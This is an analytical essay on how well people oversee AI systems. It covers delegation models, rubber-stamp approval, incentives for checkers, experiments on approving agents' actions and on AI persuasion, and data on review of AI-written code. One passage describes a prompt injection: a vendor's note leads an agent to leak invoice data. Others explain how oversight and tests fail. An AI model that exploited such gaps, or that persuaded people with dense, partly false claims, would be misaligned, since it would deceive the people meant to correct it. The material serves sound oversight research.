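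In the model, the subordinate works harder when he expects fewer of his proposals to be overruled, so $e$ would not stay at 0.9. If $e$ rose to 0.99, the supervisor's payoff at $E = 0.05$ would recover from 82 to about 90 when their aims mostly agree, but only from 31 to 33 when they don't. A fraud-detection program probably wouldn't try harder because nobody overruled it, though the company that sells it might. So a supervisor of machines may lose control without this compensation. The opposite effect may matter more for people who work with AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, which introduces work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, warns that giving an AI system too much authority can make people put in less effort. Drivers might stop checking their mirrors, and investors might look at fewer alternatives.

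Urgency also encourages rubber-stamping. Suppose the supervisor needs four minutes on average to work out whether a proposal is right, with the same chance of success in each minute, and the project earns nothing while she investigates. If one ignores interest, then under Aghion and Tirole's condition she should approve at once whenever

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge \frac{T}{4},$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes for which the decision will matter. For $\alpha = 0.9$, a decision that matters for less than 36 minutes isn't worth checking. For $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit is 1.7 minutes.

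A subordinate might not benefit from a better-informed supervisor. In the model, he volunteers information that would help her investigate only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$, that is, if he expects more from her informed choice than from getting his own way. A subordinate who is right 90% of the time therefore keeps quiet unless his aims and the supervisor's agree almost completely. This could apply to an AI system only if it has aims of its own, but it could also apply to a vendor deciding how much to reveal about how its product works.

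All these results assume that an uninformed supervisor does better by approving than by refusing. If proposals were harmful on average, she would refuse everything she hadn't examined, so a slow supervisor would block projects rather than approve them. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed supervisor can still use her formal authority to obtain information. If one of the available projects is bad for her and the subordinate can prove which one, she can withhold approval until he has ruled it out.

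An organisation chart doesn't show $\alpha$ or $E$. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often a supervisor overrules her subordinates, or by whose favour people in the organisation seek. They add that the first measure misleads when subordinates don't propose what they expect her to reject. With machines, the count would be ambiguous for another reason, since an overseer who never overrules a program may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the program may be excellent.

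### More decisions than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply a simpler model to software companies where AI agents write code and a person has to approve each change. $G$ is the number of decisions per hour that need approval, and $H$ is the number the reviewer can verify in that time. While $G$ is no greater than $H$, she can understand everything she signs. Once $G$ exceeds $\tau H$, where the threshold $\tau$ depends on the work, the reviewer and her tools, she has too little time to understand each decision, and approval becomes a ritual. They call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody with the authority to make a decision can understand it. For the bank officer, $G$ is 600 and $H$ is 15.

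They describe this change as a phase transition rather than a gradual loss of quality, but the collapse is sudden only if the reviewer must divide her time evenly among the files. Suppose she receives 30 files an hour, each of which takes four minutes to understand. If she gives each file two minutes, she understands none of them, but if she spends four minutes on every other file, she understands half. When she can choose what to read, the share she understands falls in inverse proportion to $G$, reaching 2.5% at 600 files an hour.

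Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks can make matters worse. Companies usually respond to a bad release by adding tests. A passed test is a proxy signal, an easily read sign of quality that people use instead of examining the work itself. It shows that the code does what the existing tests cover, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the change is what anyone wanted. Because test results are much quicker to read than code, a reviewer with the same hours as before shifts her attention from the code to the results. They argue that she eventually loses all familiarity with the code, and that $H$ itself shrinks.

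Romanchuk and Bondar give schematic examples and no measurements, on the grounds that their conclusion follows from their assumptions. They assume that checks leave $G$ unchanged, but good checks often reduce it. If a reliable test disposed of 97.5% of the bank officer's files before they reached her, 15 would remain each hour and she could read them all. They reply to such cases that for any fixed $H$, the problem returns at some larger $G$. This is true, but it doesn't show whether a particular company will ever reach that $G$.

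Automated checks can improve a product even when they lead its reviewer to understand less of it. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 faults, and a reviewer reads 200 changes at random. If she spots every fault in them, she catches about 20. The company then adds a test that catches 70 faults, and she relaxes and reads only 50 changes, catching one or two of the remaining 30 faults. She understands a quarter as much as before, yet the number of faults that slip through has fallen from 80 to about 28. The test cannot detect those faults, though, and hardly anyone is looking for them any more. Automated checks can therefore move real authority from the reviewer to whoever wrote the tests, even when the product improves.

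The paper on the economics of artificial general intelligence from the opening section replaces these rates with the costs of automating a task and verifying the result. In its model, the cost of automation falls much faster. Suppose an AI system writes a report for $10, and that cost halves every year. Checking the report costs $50 and gets 5% cheaper each year. Checking costs five times as much as writing at first and about 124 times as much after five years. The authors call the widening distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap.

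Whether a firm checks a report depends on who pays for mistakes. If 2% of the reports contain an error that costs the firm 1,000 dollars, an unchecked report costs it 20 dollars on average, so it saves money by skipping the 50-dollar check. If each error also costs customers 4,000 dollars, the average combined loss is 100 dollars per unchecked report. The check would then be worth making overall, but the firm would still save money by skipping it.

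The paper also gives two reasons why verification capacity may shrink. Junior staff who no longer do the routine work don't gain the experience needed to check it, and experts who record their judgment as training data help to replace themselves. It predicts that profits will move to those who can still vouch for results, such as owners of reliable data and insurers who accept liability for outcomes. Power would then go to whoever controls verification, who may not own the fastest machine. These predictions come from a model, and whether and when they come true depends on how fast the two costs fall.

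### Paying people to stay attentive

An overseer with enough time may still not use it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that reliable AI makes attentive oversight more expensive, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI, lists three ways a rational manager might respond: delay adopting the better system, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

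Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show how this works. An AI system is wrong with probability $p$. A checker chooses an effort $x$ between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe. In the simplest case she catches an error with probability $x$, and the effort costs her $x^2/2$ dollars. If she earns $R$ dollars for each correct output, effort raises her expected pay by $Rpx$, because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. She does best by choosing

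$$x = Rp,$$

so to get her to catch half the errors, the employer has to set $R = 1/(2p)$. That is 5 dollars per output if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 dollars at 1% and 500 dollars at 0.1%, although the effort costs her only 12.5 cents in each case. Between the first case and the last, the employer pays a hundred times as much to prevent a hundredth as many errors.

A cleverer contract might reduce the required pay, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, it still increases without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Their lower bound on this pay grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, however. For a risk-neutral checker, the bound triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while simple piece rates rise a hundredfold. They also assume that pay can't be negative. If a checker had to post a bond and forfeit it after missing an error, her employer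 could motivate her with much less expected pay, but few people could afford the required bond.

In this model, the overseer can lose attention without losing income. An employer who insists on real vigilance has to pay far more than the effort is worth. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model where people and AI do different parts of an investment project. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking. But an employer may decide that vigilance is no longer worth paying for, which leaves the overseer without the extra pay or real authority.

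*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the model to include workers' misjudgments of an AI system's ability, and finds that these help determine whether a more capable system improves the joint result. A checker who overrates the system would put in too little effort even under a correctly priced contract.

Yin and colleagues also propose a solution in which the employer plants errors. She corrupts a small share of the AI's outputs, whose correct answers she knows, and pays the checker a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of the outputs are planted and the bonus is 10 dollars, the checker again chooses to catch half the errors. The bonuses cost the employer 25 cents per output on average, however reliable the AI is. The method works only if the checker can't tell planted errors from real ones, and it trains the checker to look for the kinds of error the employer thought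 of planting.

Some of the evidence for the incentive account is experimental. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people accept an AI system's recommendations too readily when they are not rewarded for checking them. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. This trade-off shows the limit of any payment scheme, which can make the bank officer willing to read the files but can't make it possible to read 600 of them in an hour when each takes four minutes.

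### Control without matching speed

The approval models discussed so far all assume that someone reviews proposals one by one. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people can also exercise oversight through goals, limits and defaults. The models support this objection more than their gloomier conclusions suggest.

A person who sets a thermostat picks one of perhaps 30 temperatures, which takes about five bits, and the boiler then switches itself on and off all winter. The thermostat's feedback makes temperature errors shrink, so $\lambda$ in the data-rate theorem is less than 1 and the person needs to supply almost no further information. The shop manager could do the same with her pricing program. If software returned every price to yesterday's level unless there was a recorded reason for the change, errors would shrink instead of doubling, and she would no longer need 100 bits per second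 for her 1,000 products.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, limits of this kind raise $\alpha$. They mention rules that restrict what a subordinate may do as one way to bring his choices closer to what his supervisor wants. The supervisor who is informed only 5% of the time, and whose subordinate's aims differ widely from hers, has a payoff of 31. Being informed 80% of the time, 16 times as often, would raise it to 85. Rules that brought $\alpha$ up from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise it to 82 with no more attention from her. Her subordinate would still have real authority over most projects, however. She would get nearly what she wants while deciding little herself, and much of the disagreement is about whether to call that control.

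A supervisor can also let a machine act first and step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate needs no prior approval, but the supervisor can review the project later and reverse it at a cost. If reversing a choice costs her 30, she undoes one that would lose her 100 but accepts one that would lose her 10. She may also build a reputation for overruling only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she gives up the small decisions knowingly and could take them back.

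Large companies have long worked this way. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office paid little attention to its mature businesses and managed them through budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Head office could leave the mature businesses alone because it could learn most of what it needed to know about them from a year's profit.

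Proposals for governing AI follow the same pattern. Telukunta and colleagues are pessimistic about unaided people, but they recommend narrow permissions for each agent and spending caps enforced by outside software, so that the caps don't depend on the agent's instructions. They would send only unusual cases to a person. Wharton advises firms to have people judge when to trust an AI system instead of monitoring it constantly. That judgment is easier if the system fails in predictable places. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that a company can fill its responsibility vacuum by making someone answerable for a whole batch of changes or a whole system. They also exclude reversible and low-stakes decisions from their argument, and these make up a good deal of ordinary work.

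The bank officer could use these methods by letting freezes take effect at once but lapse after a day unless someone renews them, and by spending her time on a random sample. In a 40-hour week she could understand 600 of the 24,000 files. If 5% of the freezes were mistaken, she would find about 30 mistakes and could estimate the error rate to within roughly two percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the program is getting worse and whether to change its threshold. She would decide almost none of the individual cases, but she would know how well the program was working, which she couldn't learn by clicking "approve" every six seconds.

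Sampling works poorly for rare faults. If one freeze in 10,000 cuts off a hospital's payroll, it will happen two or three times a week, but her sample has only about a 6% chance of including a case. She would have to anticipate the fault and write a rule for it. Limits and defaults generally work only against the failures their designers imagined, and a fast machine can try many more ways of reaching its goal within the rules than those designers considered.

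Contingent delegation fails when decisions can't be reversed. It also requires someone to notice when a rule is out of date. That work is slower than approving files, but it takes people who understand the system, and their employer has less reason to pay them to check as $\alpha$ appears to rise. A supervisor who examines 5% of a machine's decisions can't easily tell whether $\alpha$ is 0.9 or has fallen to 0.6.

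Most of the control that this approach preserves goes to whoever sets the goals and limits, and the officer who used to approve freezes may have no say in them. The customer whose account is frozen has even less control, since the default that lifts the freeze after a day protects her only because someone at the bank chose it.

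## Experiments: how people judge machine output they cannot fully check

In experiments, people often approve proposals they shouldn't, even with the relevant facts in front of them. The economic models leave out this case because they assume an overseer either understands a proposal or is guessing.

In an early experiment, Green and Chen (2019) studied people who used an algorithm's risk scores to judge defendants awaiting trial. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. This is worse than rubber-stamping, which adds no new errors. The paper also cites later work in which overseers failed to notice wrong outputs or to intervene effectively. More recent experiments study oversight of AI agents' actions instead of scores, and vary what overseers see and how often they have to decide.

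### Approving an agent's actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless by itself.

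Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions, using one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the agent's pending action. The second added the exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the pending action to the relevant earlier steps.

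| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, linking them reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With each of the fuller screens, people still approved 7 of 30 actions whose harm depended on a chain of several steps. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

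The best screen took about twice as long per decision as the plainest, so an overseer using it would review about half as many requests in the same time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people kept the error rates they had in the experiment, switching from the plainest screen to the best would stop about three more harmful actions. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours on the task. In practice, the error rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request have little reason to expect one.

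### Fewer requests

People might think harder about each request if they had fewer to deal with. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests this indirectly. In the experiment, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

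One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group that decided everything blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the group with the AI filter blocked 54%, and the group with its own rules blocked 40%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's rate still differed statistically reliably from the first group's, but not from the second's. The third group had seen 10.9 requests on average instead of 18.

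The rules settled little, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. These figures aren't quite comparable, since anyone who had chosen "never" for an action no longer saw it. But counting automatic blocks as refusals and automatic executions as approvals, 60% of the excessive actions still went ahead in the third group. Yan could not establish why. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already taken precautions, but the experiment didn't test this.

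People who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. Those who saw only 10 spent about 12 seconds on each but blocked no more of the excessive ones. The three designs differed in several ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of showing people fewer actions, but it does suggest that people don't automatically use extra time to scrutinize actions more closely. Participants in all three groups felt strongly in control, so an overseer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much she is blocking.

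Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Yan counts $12 travel insurance as overreach because it was not part of the assigned task, but a participant might have been glad to have it. Hossain's experiment is clearer because its harmful actions broke an explicit instruction.

Outside an experiment, people can also turn the requests off, for example with "YOLO mode", a setting that lets an agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is a 2026 analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The reports don't show how common either problem is among users.

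### Time pressure and the first answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The evidence on whether time pressure increases it is mixed. In an experiment on diagnosing tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice generally improved participants' performance. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, possibly because of how the experiment simulated the pressure. It did seem to make the bias more severe, since performance fell further than the shortage of time alone would explain.

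*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that participants who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong, but made less use of its advice when it was right. They seem to have relied less on the AI overall without getting better at telling good advice from bad. This is a correlation, and harder cases could have caused both the longer deliberation and the mistakes. Participants also tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, which is worrying for anyone who expects overseers to be more vigilant about important decisions.

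Designers can try to protect an overseer's independence by having her record her own answer before the interface shows the machine's. This addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier experiments on the timing of advice. When the AI's recommendation came first, people were less likely to depart from it under time pressure. When they had to answer first, they tended to keep their own answer, though they were more willing to switch to the AI's if they had more time.

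A hurried overseer may therefore anchor on the machine's answer or on her own, depending on which comes first. Anchoring on her own is better only if she is more likely to be right. In another of the study's experiments, people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation at the start responded faster than those who had to decide before seeing it, and they were about as accurate. An independent judgement would take the bank officer most of the four minutes that she already can't spare.

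People also have to tolerate the extra effort of using fuller screens. On a standard workload questionnaire, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers scored the plainest screen 27 and the two fullest 43 and 44. An employer can require such a screen, but someone using an agent on her own computer may switch to automatic approval. Removing the pauses has drawbacks for users too. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said that even though they could take over from an agent at any moment, they were unsure when to check on it. They would have had to watch continuously, which defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

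### Persuasion

An overseer can approve an AI's proposal without forming an opinion of it. AI can also influence a decision by changing the decision-maker's opinion, and its speed appears to make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any of the eight strategies. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction, and giving them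 personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, explained much of these differences. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they made more claims. When told to supply evidence, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A participant therefore received roughly 16 true claims and ten false ones, instead of at most eight true and two false. The denser conversation may have taught her more, but it also gave her over four times as many errors to find.

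When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because it also means a persuader loses little by getting things wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They argued by text with members of the public, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did in the same experiment, and 4.6 points further in an analysis that pooled three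 experiments. In the pooled analysis, it also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

The researchers then tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They also made a version of the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

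| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 s | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 s | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 s | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 s | – |

Coaching improved the debaters' results by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Restricting the AI removed its entire advantage. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

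Reading speed helps to explain what the restriction changed. A listener waits 95 seconds for a debater's 54 words and, at 238 words a minute, reads them in 14 seconds, so the debater's writing speed limits the conversation. She can start on the AI's 294 words almost at once and needs about 74 seconds to read them. Her own reading speed is then the limit, so an even faster AI would probably gain little.

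Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. This explanation fits the coached debaters less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI. Perhaps each of their claims was more persuasive, or the count partly reflects something else, such as how fully a persuader develops an argument.

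It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and a machine can easily produce many arguments. Listeners were poor at judging the claims themselves, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

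The chat program may have exaggerated the AI's lead. People could not paste in text or type while waiting for an answer, so human debaters had to write every reply from scratch. A campaigner with prepared answers would be faster. The conversations were also between strangers, and people may listen differently to a friend or a doctor.

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The researchers did not test a restricted AI, so it is unclear whether speed explains the result.

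Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore matters most when a decision follows soon afterwards, such as a vote the next day or an approval within a minute. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test them.

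If the volume of information persuades people, influence may go to whoever can afford the best systems. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone has equal access, influence could go to the companies that build the systems, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one.

Neither study tested an overseer. The participants gave opinions on policy, where there is often no correct answer to look up. The bank officer, by contrast, can check a program's argument for a freeze against the file, but this would take time, and reading a long, fluent justification would use up some of it.

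### Longer periods, experts and institutions

Sessions in the two experiments on agent approval lasted about 20 minutes (Hossain and colleagues) and 11 minutes (Yan), too little time for anyone to get used to the work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Greater leniency could have been reasonable if the agents had proved reliable, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggests that they had also become less attentive. Without a randomised comparison, the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

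Practice might make overseers better, but it might also erode the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents have the same effect, and that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence concerns AI use in general, so it supports the argument less directly than a long experiment on overseers would.

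It is also uncertain how far the results apply to experts. The debaters and canvassers were expert persuaders, but the people they tried to persuade were members of the public, and those who approved agents' actions were mostly laypeople too. Knowledge appears to offer some protection, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But Mitchell and colleagues cite work on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it had passed its tests. Experts may come to rely on signs that they know usually accompany good work.

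An individual's mistakes don't show how well an institution oversees its machines. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from overseeing the whole system, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain it. They add a further layer, in which compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The approval experiments tested only the correction of single outputs. If a senior colleague audits a radiologist's diagnoses, the hospital might catch her mistakes, and a high individual error rate would then do less harm than the experiments imply.

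An institution can also make individual judgement worse. Nobody in these experiments had a growing queue, an hourly target for files or a manager who complained about refusals. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not have to justify a denial to a colleague whose work it had delayed, yet with the plainest screen they still approved more than half of the harmful requests.

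## Workplace data: who checks AI output, and what happens to the checkers

People who check AI output at work have queues, targets and colleagues waiting for an answer. Software development has the fullest record of how they cope, because the same systems log what developers produce and who checks it. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request. A reviewer, usually another developer, reads it, comments on anything that looks wrong, and approves or rejects it. Merging the request adds the change to the shared code. AI agents now write many pull requests, and other AI tools review them.

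### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By the end of that period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

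Other things also changed in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI with that of coworkers whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. In their main estimate, it reached about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

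The number of pull requests at the company increased by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers increased by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at roughly half.

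Percentages of a growing total can mislead, so the table converts these shares into counts for a company that handled 100 pull requests before the target and 310 at the end.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

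People commented on about two thirds more requests than before, but nine times as many requests went without any human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add. Still, the steady rate of comments is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful work and approved the rest after checking them less closely.

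The company kept up by sending requests through AI review and automatic approval, so fewer of them joined the slow queue for human review. During 2025, the time from first saved work to merge rose until the slowest tenth of merged requests took more than 66 hours, and this cutoff fell again in early 2026. For requests on which a person commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed near 73, above the roughly 63 hours before the surge, so careful review had not become faster. The company had few quick alternatives because its reviewers were developers with their own rising output to deliver, and a newly hired reviewer would first have had to learn the code.

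None of this did visible damage. The share of requests that developers merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs.

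These measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but little else. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when review is lenient, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. None of the measures covers outages, undiscovered faults, or code that will be hard to change in three years. If the volume of code tripled and the error rate stayed constant, the number of errors would also triple.

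### Code review on GitHub

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code review in two periods at 224 organisations that develop AI software openly on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The first period is the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, and the second is October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI had a human review, roughly the same share as in 2024. For those with a trace of AI, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

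That gap nearly disappears if each project is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. Suppose three developers merge 1,000 AI-written pull requests and review 40% of them, while 30 developers on another project merge 100 and review 80%. People have reviewed 44% of all the pull requests, but the average review rate weighted by contributors is 76%. In the real data for February 2026, people reviewed 62% of the AI-assisted pull requests and 80% of the others, but weighted by contributors the rates were 75% and 76%.

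Both calculations are correct. The first suggests that a lot of AI-written code enters these projects without a second person looking at it, while the second suggests that most developers don't hold it to a laxer standard. A few very productive projects account for much of the difference.

Human review is least common for the accounts that submit the most. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter. The share of their requests with a human review fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories active throughout the study. Meanwhile, these accounts' share of all merged requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. The study classified them by volume alone, so some may run older kinds of automation that need little checking.

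Reviewers also commented less per line. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted requests and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. But regular contributors were submitting 2.8 times as much code at the median, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on.

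Traces of AI appeared in 17% of requests at the end, but this is a minimum because some tools leave no trace. Some of the code counted as human was therefore written by AI, which would make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

### Why the counts disagree

Two further studies start from the same public collection of AI-written pull requests on GitHub and seem to contradict each other. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of AI-written requests received no review. Within the same repositories, however, AI requests were reviewed slightly more often than human ones (71% against 65%). *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) looked at requests that people had submitted with an agent's help. Of those that were merged, 79% had no review or comment from anyone other than the submitter or an AI tool, compared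 with 20% for purely human requests.

Part of the answer is who counts as a reviewer. Most of the reviews in Duma and colleagues' data came from AI tools. Among reviewed requests, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI ones and 25% of the human ones. But by their counts, at least one person took part in reviewing 30% of all AI requests and 31% of all human ones.

The two studies disagree far more about human code than about AI code. Duma and colleagues counted 69% of the human requests as having no review by a person. Gao and colleagues count ordinary comments as well as formal reviews, and their sample of human requests is about thirty times as large. Whether AI code appears to get less scrutiny than human code therefore depends heavily on which human code it is compared with.

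Recorded review also depends on which account submits the request. When an agent submitted a request from its own account, people almost always took part, and fewer than 2% of those merged had no human comment or review. The person who gave the agent its task can appear in that record as the reviewer. If she submits the agent's work under her own name, she may read every line and leave no record of it, so the 79% shows only that no second person looked. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people use agents mainly for easy tasks, which would need less review, though they did not test this.

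The number of comments doesn't show how closely people read the code either. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on AI requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check. Such an order might come from someone who had studied the code or from someone who had only seen that the check failed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code. At He and colleagues' company, both took the same number of rounds, but AI-written requests drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. So when people do review AI code, they don't seem to approve it with less scrutiny than other code.

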